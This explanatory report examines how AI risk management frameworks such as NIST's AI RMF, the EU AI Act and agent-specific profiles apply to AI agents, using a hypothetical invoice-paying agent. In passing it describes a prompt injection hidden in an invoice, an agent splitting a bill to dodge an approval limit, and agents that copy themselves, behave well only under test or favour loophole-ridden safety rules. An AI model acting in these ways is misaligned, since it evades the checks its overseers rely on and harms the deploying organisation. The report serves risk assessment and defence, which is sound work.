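# Risk assessment frameworks for AI agents, with incident reporting and benchmarks

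## Risk management frameworks and AI agents: the basics

A risk management framework is a set procedure, with named responsibilities, that an organisation uses to identify how its work could cause harm, estimate how likely and serious each harm would be, decide how to respond, and later check whether its judgments were right. Engineers and insurers used such procedures long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known versions for AI date from 2023 and were designed mainly for models that produce something for a person to use, such as a credit score or a paragraph of text. An AI agent uses a model to pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction, so a mistake such as a wrong payment or a deleted file can take effect before anyone has reviewed it. Agents also pass work to one another, so a failure in one can spread to others.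 Organisations that want to use agents therefore have to extend the frameworks. Their evidence consists mainly of test results from before an agent goes into service and records of what went wrong afterwards.

### How an agent works

An agent is built around a model, a program that takes in text (often images too) and returns text. The model can pay a bill or open a file only through a scaffold, the software around it that supplies instructions, memory and tools. A tool is a function that the scaffold can run when the model requests it, such as a database search or a call to a bank's payment interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes agents similarly, with users often stating a goal in ordinary language and the system then repeatedly planning, reasoning and using tools until it reaches that goal.

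An agent works in a loop of observing, deciding and acting. The scaffold first sends the model one long text containing the goal, the standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with text that may name a tool and the values to run it with, such as a payment tool with supplier number 4417 and an amount of €1,860. The scaffold then checks that the agent has permission, runs the tool and adds the result to the record. The next turn begins with that longer record, and the loop ends when the model returns a closing message or the scaffold reaches its step limit.

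An agent can affect the outside world only through its scaffold, so the natural place for a safeguard is just before a tool runs. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) puts run-time checks at this point so that software can inspect an action before it has consequences.

Memory is a less obvious source of trouble, and it can cause failures even without an attacker. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the record exceeds that limit, the scaffold shortens it, usually by replacing the older part with a summary. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a routine summary can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", after which the agent carries on as if nobody had given it.

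### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical manufacturer receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and uses an agent to pay them. The company buys access to the model from an outside developer. Its own IT department wrote the scaffold, so the company is both the agent's developer and its deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. The agent has five tools.

| Tool | What the agent can do with it | Limits |
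|---|---|---|
| Messages | Read invoices and attachments; write to suppliers, staff and other agents | Accounts-payable mailbox only |
| Supplier register | Look up a supplier and its bank account | Read only |
| Order system | Look up what the company ordered and at what price | Read only |
| Payment interface | Issue a bank transfer | Approved suppliers only; the scaffold holds any payment whose account number differs from the register; above €5,000 a clerk must approve |
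| Notes | Store remarks about a supplier for later invoices | None on content |

The limits resemble those in Koch's worked example, where a purchasing agent may order only from approved vendors and needs human approval for orders above €5,000. That threshold is illustrative, and no standard prescribes it. The scaffold logs every action with its values and result, as in Koch's example.

For an ordinary invoice, the agent opens the message, looks up the supplier, looks up the order, checks whether the goods have arrived, issues the payment and stores a note. These six tool calls per invoice add up to about 60,000 a month.

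The invoice agent works with several other agents. A purchasing agent places the company's orders and confirms deliveries, and a supplier-records agent keeps the supplier register up to date, including bank details. Both run on the same model as the invoice agent. Many suppliers also have their own billing agents, which send the invoices and answer questions about them. The company has no control over those agents. Together, all of these agents form a multi-agent system, which is two or more agents that exchange messages, tasks or resources.

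### Model, agent system and deployment

When an AI agent makes a wrong payment, the fault may lie in the model, in the agent system that combines the model with a scaffold, or in the deployment, meaning the particular use and the organisation around it. If the model reads €1.250,00, which is German notation for one thousand two hundred and fifty euros, as €1.25, the fault is in the model and would appear in any product that uses it. If the bank's interface responds slowly and the scaffold treats the transfer as failed and sends it again, the fault is in the agent system, which pays the supplier twice even though the model made no mistake. The fault is in the deployment if the clerk who approves larger payments has sixty to review every day and stops reading them. Psychologists call this tendency to trust automated output without enough scrutiny "automation bias", and improving the model or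 the scaffold will not correct it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws the same distinction, stating that a safe model is not enough and that the agent's prompts, tools and environment also need safe design. An assessor who tests only the model therefore examines only part of the system. Different people know about the other parts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observes in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that developers often lack information about how others will use a system, while deployers may not notice that their own use carries risks the developer never considered. The invoice agent's model, for example, was built by a developer who has never seen the manufacturer's suppliers, and the manufacturer uses it without having seen its training data.

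### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defines it as a condition, while the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as an event or activity. The difference is slight for most purposes. Under either definition, a hazard exists before anything has gone wrong. One hazard for the invoice agent is that an invoice can list a bank account number that does not belong to the supplier.

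Likelihood is the chance that harm follows, over a stated period or number of uses. The figure can't be interpreted without that period or number, because one per cent per year and one per cent per invoice are very different likelihoods. Severity is the size of the harm, measured in euros, injuries or another suitable unit. The standards bodies ISO and IEC define risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, as quoted in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). NIST's definition is nearly the same.

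Some invented figures show how the terms fit together. Say that one invoice in 1,000 carries a false account number, that the agent pays every one of them, and that the average loss is €2,000. The expected loss is then

10,000 × 0.001 × €2,000 = €20,000 a month.

This is the inherent risk, the risk before safeguards are counted. If the scaffold checks each account number against the register and stops nine in ten false numbers, the expected loss falls to €2,000 a month, which is the residual risk. The check misses the tenth because a fraudster has already got that number into the register.

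An average of this kind can mislead. A fault might have a one in 10,000 chance in any month of sending 4,000 payments of €5,000 to a stranger in a single night. The expected loss is again €2,000 a month, yet no finance director would treat a possible loss of €20 million the same way as frequent small frauds. Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981 to describe a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* applies their scheme to AI. An assessor who works this way keeps the list of scenarios instead of replacing it with a single total.

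NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk* defines inherent risk as the risk that exists when management has taken no direct or focused action to alter its severity. This is somewhat artificial for an agent, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests before the deployer saw it. An inherent-risk figure therefore means little unless the assessor lists the safeguards it excludes. NIST gives two definitions of residual risk in one document. One, from an ISO guide, is the risk that remains after treatment, and the other is "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Taken literally, the second definition would leave out the false account number that slips past the scaffold's check, because the company has partly mitigated that risk. The ISO definition is therefore better to work with.

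No one can eliminate residual risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that an advanced AI system is safe, compares this to nuclear power, where running a plant always carries some chance of a radiological spill, and regulators, users and developers must decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST does not prescribe a level of tolerance, so two companies can follow its framework faithfully and still accept very different risks.

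### The cycle, and NIST's four functions

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* distinguishes risk assessment, which identifies, evaluates and reports a system's risks, from risk management, the continuous process that includes assessments. It says people often conflate the two. Most frameworks arrange risk management as a cycle in which the organisation sets the context, identifies what could go wrong, estimates the risks, treats them, monitors the system in use and reviews the whole procedure before starting again.

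NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and is now revising it, according to a notice on its web page *AI RMF Core* (2023). Since the end of September 2026, US federal documents have often used "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because President Trump ordered agencies to change the name. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order kept the existing legal definition.

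The framework divides risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), with 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, for example that the organisation has documented its risk tolerance. NIST warns against treating these as a checklist or a fixed order of steps, so the functions match the cycle only loosely.

Govern covers the standing arrangements that the other functions depend on: policies, training, an inventory of AI systems, rules for third-party software, and a plan for retiring a system safely. Under this function, the manufacturer makes the head of finance accountable for the agent's payments and gives someone the authority to switch the agent off.

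Map covers setting the context and identifying risks. The company writes down what the agent is for, who could suffer from its errors, which parts come from outside the company and how people will oversee it. One subcategory also calls for a first estimate of the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, based on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. By the end, the company should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

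In the Measure function, the company tests the estimate. It chooses metrics, starting with those for the most significant risks, and records which risks it cannot measure. It has to show that the agent performs adequately under conditions similar to those of its deployment, which here means using real invoices, including stained ones and ones in unusual currencies. People other than the front-line developers should take part in the assessment. Measure continues after deployment, since its subcategories include monitoring the system's behavior in production and checking whether the metrics work well.

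In the Manage function, the company decides how to respond to risks. NIST lists four options: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds an order of preference from safety engineering, which is to remove the hazard if possible and otherwise reduce its likelihood or severity. The manufacturer could remove the false-account hazard by accepting invoices only through a portal that has no field for an account number. If suppliers won't use a portal, the comparison with the register lowers the likelihood and the €5,000 limit lowers the severity. Insurance would transfer part of the loss. Leaving all payments to people would avoid the agent's risk, and NIST wants organisations to consider alternatives without AI. Manage also includes plans for monitoring, for overriding the agent and for recovering from incidents, while the periodic review of the whole process falls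 under Govern.

NIST leaves sector- and technology-specific details to profiles, which are supplements that adapt the general framework to one kind of use. It also postponed evaluating whether the framework works, so wide adoption is not evidence that organisations following it do less harm.

Two international standards complement it. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on how an organisation can bring AI into its existing risk management. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and internal audits through which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. Certification has limits for AI agents because, as Koch argues, an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent still lacks meaningful controls when it acts.

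All three instruments are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding. Most AI risk management is also voluntary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated their own safety frameworks for advanced AI in 2025, and only a small number of regulatory regimes had begun to turn such practices into legal duties.

### Evidence before use and evidence from use

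An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks in a test environment, with a rule for scoring what the agent does. It lets an assessor count failures under repeatable conditions before the agent handles real money. That count may not carry over to real invoices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-deployment results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk after deployment.

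An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, though laws and databases define incidents differently. An assessor can learn from it that a particular failure happens in use, and sometimes how. The report alone doesn't give a failure rate, because that also depends on how many tasks the system handled: three wrong payments are 1% of 300 invoices but 0.03% of 10,000.

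## Which features of agents existing frameworks miss

An assessor could apply all four of NIST's functions to the invoice agent without finding a rule that excludes it. But the frameworks, and the laws and standards around them, are based on assumptions about how software behaves. Seven features of agents break those assumptions: autonomy, access to tools and credentials, long sequences of actions, persistent memory, delegation to other agents, speed, and open-ended purpose.

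### Autonomy and access

Many oversight rules assume that a person reviews a system's output before it takes effect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) finds this assumption in ISO/IEC DIS 42105, a draft international guide to human oversight, which presupposes a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer. The invoice agent sends most of its payments straight to the bank. If a clerk approves sixty larger payments on each of 21 working days, about 8,700 of the month's 10,000 payments go out without prior review. Sending every payment to the clerk would not help much, because 476 invoices a day at one minute each would fill the working day. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that such a routine would comply with the EU's rule on human oversight in form only.

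Access rules assume that a user who stays within their permissions is behaving acceptably. Nobody would rely entirely on this assumption for human staff, but a clerk who misuses a password at least knows that it is wrong, which an agent may not. Nannini and colleagues add that conventional identity management relies on fixed policies and human log-ins, whereas one agent may hold credentials for email, cloud servers and payments at once.

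The invoice agent is allowed to read order prices and write to suppliers. A supplier could hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to reply with the prices the company pays a competing supplier. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads and meant to redirect it. If the agent obeys, it leaks confidential prices without exceeding its permissions. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, who found that current defences do not stop agents from doing harm through permissions they legitimately hold.

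### Sequences and memory

Tests and approval rules usually judge one output or one action at a time. Fina, in *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, argues that an agent's harm rarely comes from a single output but builds up over a course of behaviour. Suppose an agent can pay invoices below €5,000 without a clerk's approval, and a supplier sends one for €14,400. The agent's goal is to pay on time, so it asks the supplier's billing agent to issue three invoices of €4,800 instead. It matches each one to the order, confirms that the goods have arrived, and pays. The agent has permission to write to suppliers, and the account number is right. A reviewer who looked at any one of these steps would approve it, but together they let the agent pay €14,400 without the clerk's approval.

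*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a real trial with a similar pattern, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found products that employees wanted and adjusted its stock to demand, but it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Any one discount is ordinary for a shop, but by the end of the month the shop had lost money. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt also object to the EU AI Act's use of accuracy as a measure of performance, because many agent tasks have no single correct answer. Accuracy would miss the split invoices for a different reason, because the agent paid the right supplier the right total.

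An agent with memory can change after testing, which breaks the assumption that the system in use is the one that was tested. Product law handles later changes through a test of whether someone has modified the product. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, a software update creates a new product if it changes the product's functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and it reaches the market or goes into service. Nannini and colleagues point out that this test suits firmware updates, which happen at a definite moment; an agent, by contrast, can change a little with every note it writes to memory.

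Suppose that in March a manager tells an invoice agent to pay one trusted supplier before the warehouse has confirmed delivery, and the agent stores the note "pay on receipt of invoice". In June it follows the note and pays for goods that never arrive. Nobody has changed the model, the scaffold or the standing instructions, so a log of software changes would be empty. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider may not put a high-risk agent on the EU market if it cannot trace such drift in behaviour, although the EU has since postponed the relevant rules to December 2027 at the earliest.

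### Delegation and speed

An impact assessment normally begins with a list of the people a system may affect. ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard on such assessments, suits a single agent, according to Nannini and colleagues. It offers no method for assessing an agent that hands work to other agents, whose actions may affect people not on the first agent's list.

Delegation can also undermine a safeguard. If a fraudster emails the supplier-records agent and persuades it to change a supplier's bank details, the invoice agent finds that the false account number on the invoice matches the one in the register, and pays. An assessor who examined only the invoice agent would report that its account check worked.

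The European Commission has moved towards assessing connected agents together. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 treat agents that feed data to a decision-making system as part of one system when a provider works out whether it is high-risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). This helps less with the suppliers' billing agents, which belong to other companies. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges harms that arise only when agents interact, but Gardhouse and Oueslati object in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that it gives no guidance on mitigating them.

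An agent's speed matters because monitoring reduces harm only if someone has time to act on it. Take the scaffold fault that pays suppliers twice when the bank's interface is slow. If the slowdown starts at ten in the evening and the agent works through a backlog of 3,000 invoices at one every six seconds, it has paid them all twice by three in the morning. Every duplicate goes to an approved supplier at the right account number. A human clerk making the same mistake would make perhaps a few dozen double payments before a colleague noticed. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, warns more generally that a failure can pass through every connected system before a person detects it.

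### Open-ended purpose and Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU AI Act, in force since 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9 requires a risk management system for them. Fina argues that this article rests on the assumptions that a system has a defined purpose, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses, and a tractable distribution of possible harms. Fina considers all three false for a general-purpose agent, which is valuable because it does whatever the user needs. *Mind The Gap* (2026) raises a related objection, that agents reach goals by routes nobody programmed.

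The Act's text supports Fina's point about intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider (the Act's term for the developer of a system) must analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand to suit that purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider can set thresholds for a system that "pays supplier invoices", but it is hard to see what they would be for one that "helps the office with anything".

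The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still does not let a provider avoid Article 9 by describing its system vaguely. A provider that presents a system as broadly useful, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as intending those uses too. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. The guidelines are non-binding, and they address whether Article 9 applies but not how to test an agent that has no fixed job.

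Fina's description of misuse is too narrow. Article 3 includes misuse that may result from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems", so it could cover a supplier's billing agent drawing the invoice agent into improper use. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers more narrowly to "readily predictable human behaviour", but it also asks providers to consider how the system interacts with its environment. Article 9 describes a continuous process in which the provider must evaluate other risks that emerge from data on the system's use. The provider could therefore add unforeseen risks such as the split invoices once somebody noticed them, but only after the agent had gone into service.

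The third assumption is largely present. The provider must judge that the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable, which presupposes that it can list the hazards and weigh them together. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* offers a partial solution, in which software rules check each action and a versioned record lets an auditor reproduce any decision about risk. This would meet the requirement for a documented process, but it would not show that whoever wrote the rules had considered the right harms.

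Article 9 may not apply to the invoice agent, because it covers only high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues class invoice-processing agents as high-risk only if they assess creditworthiness. Even if the agent were high-risk, the article concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it would not cover the manufacturer's own loss of €20 million. The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

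An agent's purpose can also widen without anyone deciding that it should. Staff who find the invoice agent helpful might start asking it whether a sole trader who wants payment in advance is creditworthy. The company assessed the agent only for paying bills, so the assessment would not cover this use.

### The exclusion in US banking guidance

Banks have managed "model risk", the risk of loss from faulty or misused models, for longer than most industries. The main US guidance was written in 2011, long before today's agents, and was known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Three banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve published the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in its own bulletin.

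That bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore outside the guidance's scope. It also rescinds the 2011 guidance, so banks cannot rely on the older text instead. The definition of a model would fit agents poorly anyway, since it covers methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates, which include credit scores but not payment instructions. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance still applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. A bank can use it to validate the model that scores a loan applicant, but not the agent that reads the score and writes to the applicant.

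The practical effect is limited because the guidance is unenforceable and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also plan to ask the industry for information about agentic AI, but had not yet done so on 9 July 2026, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

### How the Eticas taxonomy counted the gaps

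Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, tried to measure how well existing frameworks cover agents. Their firm, Eticas, sells AI audits and keeps a list of risks for its auditors to test. Eight categories of that list are public, and one of them is agentic AI. Eticas auditors compared the categories by hand with 18 laws, standards and risk catalogues, and graded each match as exact, close or one of three weaker kinds. The published table gives each category its best match in each framework, so one closely matching risk is enough for a whole category to count as covered. Counting the cells for four of the eight categories gives these totals:

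| Category | Frameworks with a close or exact match | Weaker match only | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

Five frameworks closely match agentic AI: AIUC-1 (a certification scheme for agents), a Cloud Security Alliance profile, a list of ten agent risks from the security group OWASP, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, and AIR 2024 (an academic catalogue). The EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework match it less closely. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's profile for generative AI don't match it at all.

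In the comparison by Galdon Clavell and colleagues, neither of the binding instruments, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, closely matches any of the agent risks. Their table does show a close match with AIR 2024, which they overlook when they conclude that only frameworks from 2025 or later cover agents directly. Environmental impact has four close matches, fewer than agents have.

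The method also makes the gap look wider than it is. An attack on an agent's tools may count under security and misuse, a category that the EU AI Act and NIST's framework both match closely. A blank cell means that Eticas found no equivalent in that framework for its agent-specific risks, but an organisation that followed the framework might still control some of them under another heading.

### Whether agents need their own framework

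The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes the Act's existing definitions as "sufficient to cover AI agents", but calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary. Nannini and colleagues explain that lawmakers chose a general definition based on what systems do so that they would not have to rewrite it whenever designs changed. Stanley, in *Thoughts on NIST's Draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI*, defends technology-neutral wording on similar grounds and notes that most organisations already have inventories, access controls, monitoring and plans for incidents. FDD likewise wants NIST to update its security standards rather than start again.

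Frameworks also create paperwork. Nannini and colleagues name three overlapping documents on AI cybersecurity, from ISO/IEC, the European telecoms standards body ETSI and the EU's own standards committees, with no published table showing which requirements correspond. A company that needs more than one has to work that out for itself. Another framework just for agents would add more forms, probably for the same people who ought to be reading the payment logs.

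These arguments are most convincing for tools and credentials. Security engineers have long given each user or program only the access it needs, and the invoice agent's read-only view of the supplier register is an ordinary example. FDD finds a gap even here, because NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, assumes that an organisation can attribute each logged action to a particular actor, which is difficult when agents create further agents. Familiar measures, such as approval thresholds and a cap on payments per hour, also work for autonomy and speed. The arguments hold only partly for memory. A company's normal procedure for approving software changes would catch the note from March if the company treated the agent's notes as part of the software, but few would think to do so.

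Long sequences of actions are harder to handle because an access control decides on one request at a time. It cannot recognise that three permitted payments amount to one forbidden payment unless someone has written a rule that covers the payments together. When an agent's purpose is open-ended, the assessor has no fixed set of uses to test, however general the framework. The company can manage delegation among its own agents if one assessment covers them all, but it can control its suppliers' billing agents only through contracts.

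Fina and Stanley disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Fina proposes a separate framework for agents. Stanley would keep the general one and add a short annex on common types of deployment, because in long workflows the risk lies in the whole course of actions and in what the system remembers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also recommends that a framework for agents follow established risk standards and extend them to autonomous behaviour. Sequences of actions, open-ended purpose and delegation require methods that the general frameworks lack, but a profile can supply those methods without a second set of rules for everything else.

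## What the extended frameworks add at each step

Three sets of guidance from early 2026 adapt risk management to agents, and in December NIST published a draft revision of its own framework. None of them is binding.

Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. It builds on NIST's four functions and adds guidance for agents under their numbered subcategories. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) had already written a supplement for general-purpose models at the same research centre, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, summarised the agent profile at length and often wrote that it "mandates" a measure, but a university has no power to mandate such measures.

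Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 for organisations that want to use agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. A May update, version 1.5, added best practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

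Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 30 April. The US National Security Agency announced it as a guide to the risks of agents in critical infrastructure, including defence (NSA, 2026).

On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to AI RMF 1.0, for public comment. The diagram in the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so companies that have organized their work under those headings can probably keep them. However, the provisions under each heading could be very different, and the headings do not show how far the draft covers tools, memory or delegation. The Berkeley profile extends version 1.0.

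### Govern: how much the agent may decide

Under NIST's original Govern function, an organisation should have policies, named roles and an inventory of systems. Madkour and colleagues also want the policies to cover which decisions the agent may make, which tools it may use and whether it may set its own intermediate aims, called sub-goals. The invoice agent that asked a supplier to split a €14,400 bill into three had set itself a sub-goal. A policy on sub-goals might not have prevented this, but whoever wrote it would have had to consider the possibility.

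The Berkeley profile calls for stricter governance of more autonomous agents, using a scale of six autonomy levels. At L0 a person controls everything directly, and at L5 the agent is fully autonomous and its users only observe. Agents at L4 and L5 need extra safeguards, including an emergency shutdown, comprehensive logs and role-based permissions.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from most to least. At the first, the agent proposes each step and a person approves it. At the second, the person and agent work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database. At the third, the agent needs approval only for failures or critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the agent works without approval, although someone may audit its actions afterwards.

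The invoice agent does not fit neatly into either scale. Its €5,000 approval limit matches IMDA's third level, but the company's staff are only observers for the about 8,700 smaller payments each month. If the company labels the agent by its most closely supervised payments, it may conclude that the safeguards for L4 and L5 do not apply. Classifying the agent by its most autonomous action would be safer.

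Both documents also divide responsibility among more parties than a conventional policy would. Under the Berkeley profile, model developers should build defences suited to the agent's autonomy, and vendors should explain the risks of the workflow and assess its security. Business customers should write safeguards for agents into their purchasing contracts and require vendors to disclose the agent's level of autonomy. The manufacturer could require the same disclosure in its supply contracts, since it has no other control over its suppliers' billing agents.

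IMDA gives more attention to the staff who work with an agent. It says they should know what the agent can do, what data it can see and what they themselves are responsible for. They also need to maintain their own skills, because a clerk who has not processed an invoice for two years may no longer recognise a suspicious one. IMDA also wants organisations to audit regularly whether human oversight still works. The manufacturer could slip a few false invoices into the sixty that its clerk reviews each day and count how many the clerk approves. This test would take little effort and would measure how well the oversight works, whereas most policies only give the job title of the person responsible for it.

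### Map: what the agent can do and what could go wrong

The Map function begins with a system's purpose, which is a poor starting point for an agent that does whatever its user asks. IMDA offers a better one by separating an agent's action-space (the actions it can take) from its autonomy (how far it decides when and how to act). An assessor can list a general office assistant's tools and permissions without having to predict everything it will be used for.

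The list records whether each tool works only in a sandbox (a closed environment that cannot affect other systems), reaches the organisation's internal systems or reaches outside services. It also records whether the agent can change data or only read it. The invoice agent's supplier register is internal and read-only, while its payment interface is external and moves money. IMDA adds reversibility as a separate factor, since a bank transfer to a fraudster is much harder to reverse than a wrong entry in the notes.

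This method is less useful for computer-use agents, which operate a screen and browser and, as IMDA points out, can take any action a person could take on the same computer. If the manufacturer replaced the invoice agent's five tools with a browser and a clerk's log-in, the agent could edit the previously read-only register whenever the clerk had permission to. The assessor would then have to examine everything the log-in allows, and very few companies know what their own staff accounts allow.

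After describing the agent, the assessor has to identify what could go wrong. The April guidance sorts risks into five categories, which all apply to the invoice agent and its neighbours:

- **Privilege.** An agent has more access than it needs, so an attacker who compromises it can do more damage. This would happen if the invoice agent could edit bank details as well as read them.
- **Design and configuration.** Someone has set the system up insecurely, for example by giving all three of the company's agents one shared password.
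- **Behaviour.** The agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody wanted, as when it splits an invoice to avoid the approval limit.
- **Structural.** Connections between systems create new ways to fail. A fraudster can persuade the supplier-records agent to change an account number that the invoice agent then trusts.
- **Accountability.** The company cannot work out which agent did something, or why.

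IMDA sorts risks mainly by outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. The Berkeley profile has seven categories, ranging from discrimination and privacy to loss of control. The three schemes overlap, and an assessor can usefully combine two of them. Classing the split invoices as an "unauthorised action" helps the assessor estimate how bad the result would be, and also classing them as a "behaviour risk" helps the assessor see that tighter passwords would not help. Madkour and colleagues complain that taxonomies of agent risk vary widely and that organisations apply them inconsistently.

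The Berkeley profile covers much more extreme risks than the other schemes, including agents that copy themselves and acquire resources, agents that behave well only while someone is testing them, and agents that automate parts of a biological attack. It also includes a scenario directly relevant to governance, in which a company asks an agent to help draft its own safety rules and the agent quietly favours rules with loopholes. These risks matter for developers of advanced models, but a manufacturer that uses an agent to pay invoices will find much of the profile irrelevant and will need someone with enough expertise to identify which parts.

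An ordinary deployer will get more use from the profile's warning that an agent's risk is not the sum of the risks of its separate functions. Reading prices and writing to suppliers are each harmless alone, but an agent that can do both can leak prices. Five tools make ten pairs, which a deployer can check in an afternoon, but thirty tools make 435. Checking pairs also leaves out the longer sequences that make agents hard to assess.

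The profile's Map function also covers when people should step in. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critique of the profile, subcategory Map 3.5 recommends checkpoints after a set period without supervision, after a set number of calls to other software, or when someone makes a request outside the agent's defined scope.

### Measure: testing the agent in its surroundings

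Version 1.0 already asks for tests under conditions similar to deployment. For agents, the Berkeley profile specifies that testers should simulate partial system failures, resource shortages, deadlines and sudden changes in the environment. One such test for the invoice agent is to slow down the bank's interface. The scaffold that sends every delayed transfer twice would fail this test within minutes, but a test on ten thousand ordinary invoices with a fast connection would never reveal the fault.

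The second addition is comparison. Testers should compare a team of agents with single agents that work on separate pieces of the same task, to tell which failures come from the interaction. Suppose the supplier-records agent and the invoice agent each handle 1,000 test cases properly, but 12 payments go to the wrong account when they work together. The company then knows to look at what passes between them. Under the profile, testers should also compare the agent with people doing similar work, where such figures exist, and with its own earlier results. The comparison over time could catch the slow effects of memory if the company tests the agent with its accumulated notes rather than an empty file.

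For security, Madkour and colleagues propose that testers first examine the protection that works outside the model's reasoning, then the model's own resistance to manipulation. In the first stage, the manufacturer could send the scaffold a payment request with a false account number, without involving the model, and check that the scaffold holds it. In the second, it could hide instructions in an invoice and see whether the agent obeys. If the developer later replaces the model, only the second result becomes invalid.

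IMDA's shorter list of new things to test includes overall execution accuracy, adherence to policy and use of tools. The split invoices show why policy needs its own test, since the agent completed its task and used its tools properly. The agent would still pass the policy test unless the written policy applied the €5,000 limit to the whole purchase rather than to each payment. The April guidance adds that organisations should keep reassessing agents as threats change.

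Organisations still choose their own metrics, as they do under version 1.0. Madkour and colleagues concede that many measurement techniques are underdeveloped, particularly for behaviour that emerges between agents, for deception and for long-term harm. They add that models can sometimes recognise a test, which weakens any conclusion drawn from good behaviour during it. An organisation could therefore try to measure everything they require and still have little confidence in some of the results. Numerical scoring schemes, which combine several judgments into one figure, have the same weakness.

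### Manage: approval, monitoring and shutdown

Under the general frameworks, an organisation treats its risks. The extended frameworks add treatments for agents, most of which limit what an agent can do or make it easier to stop.

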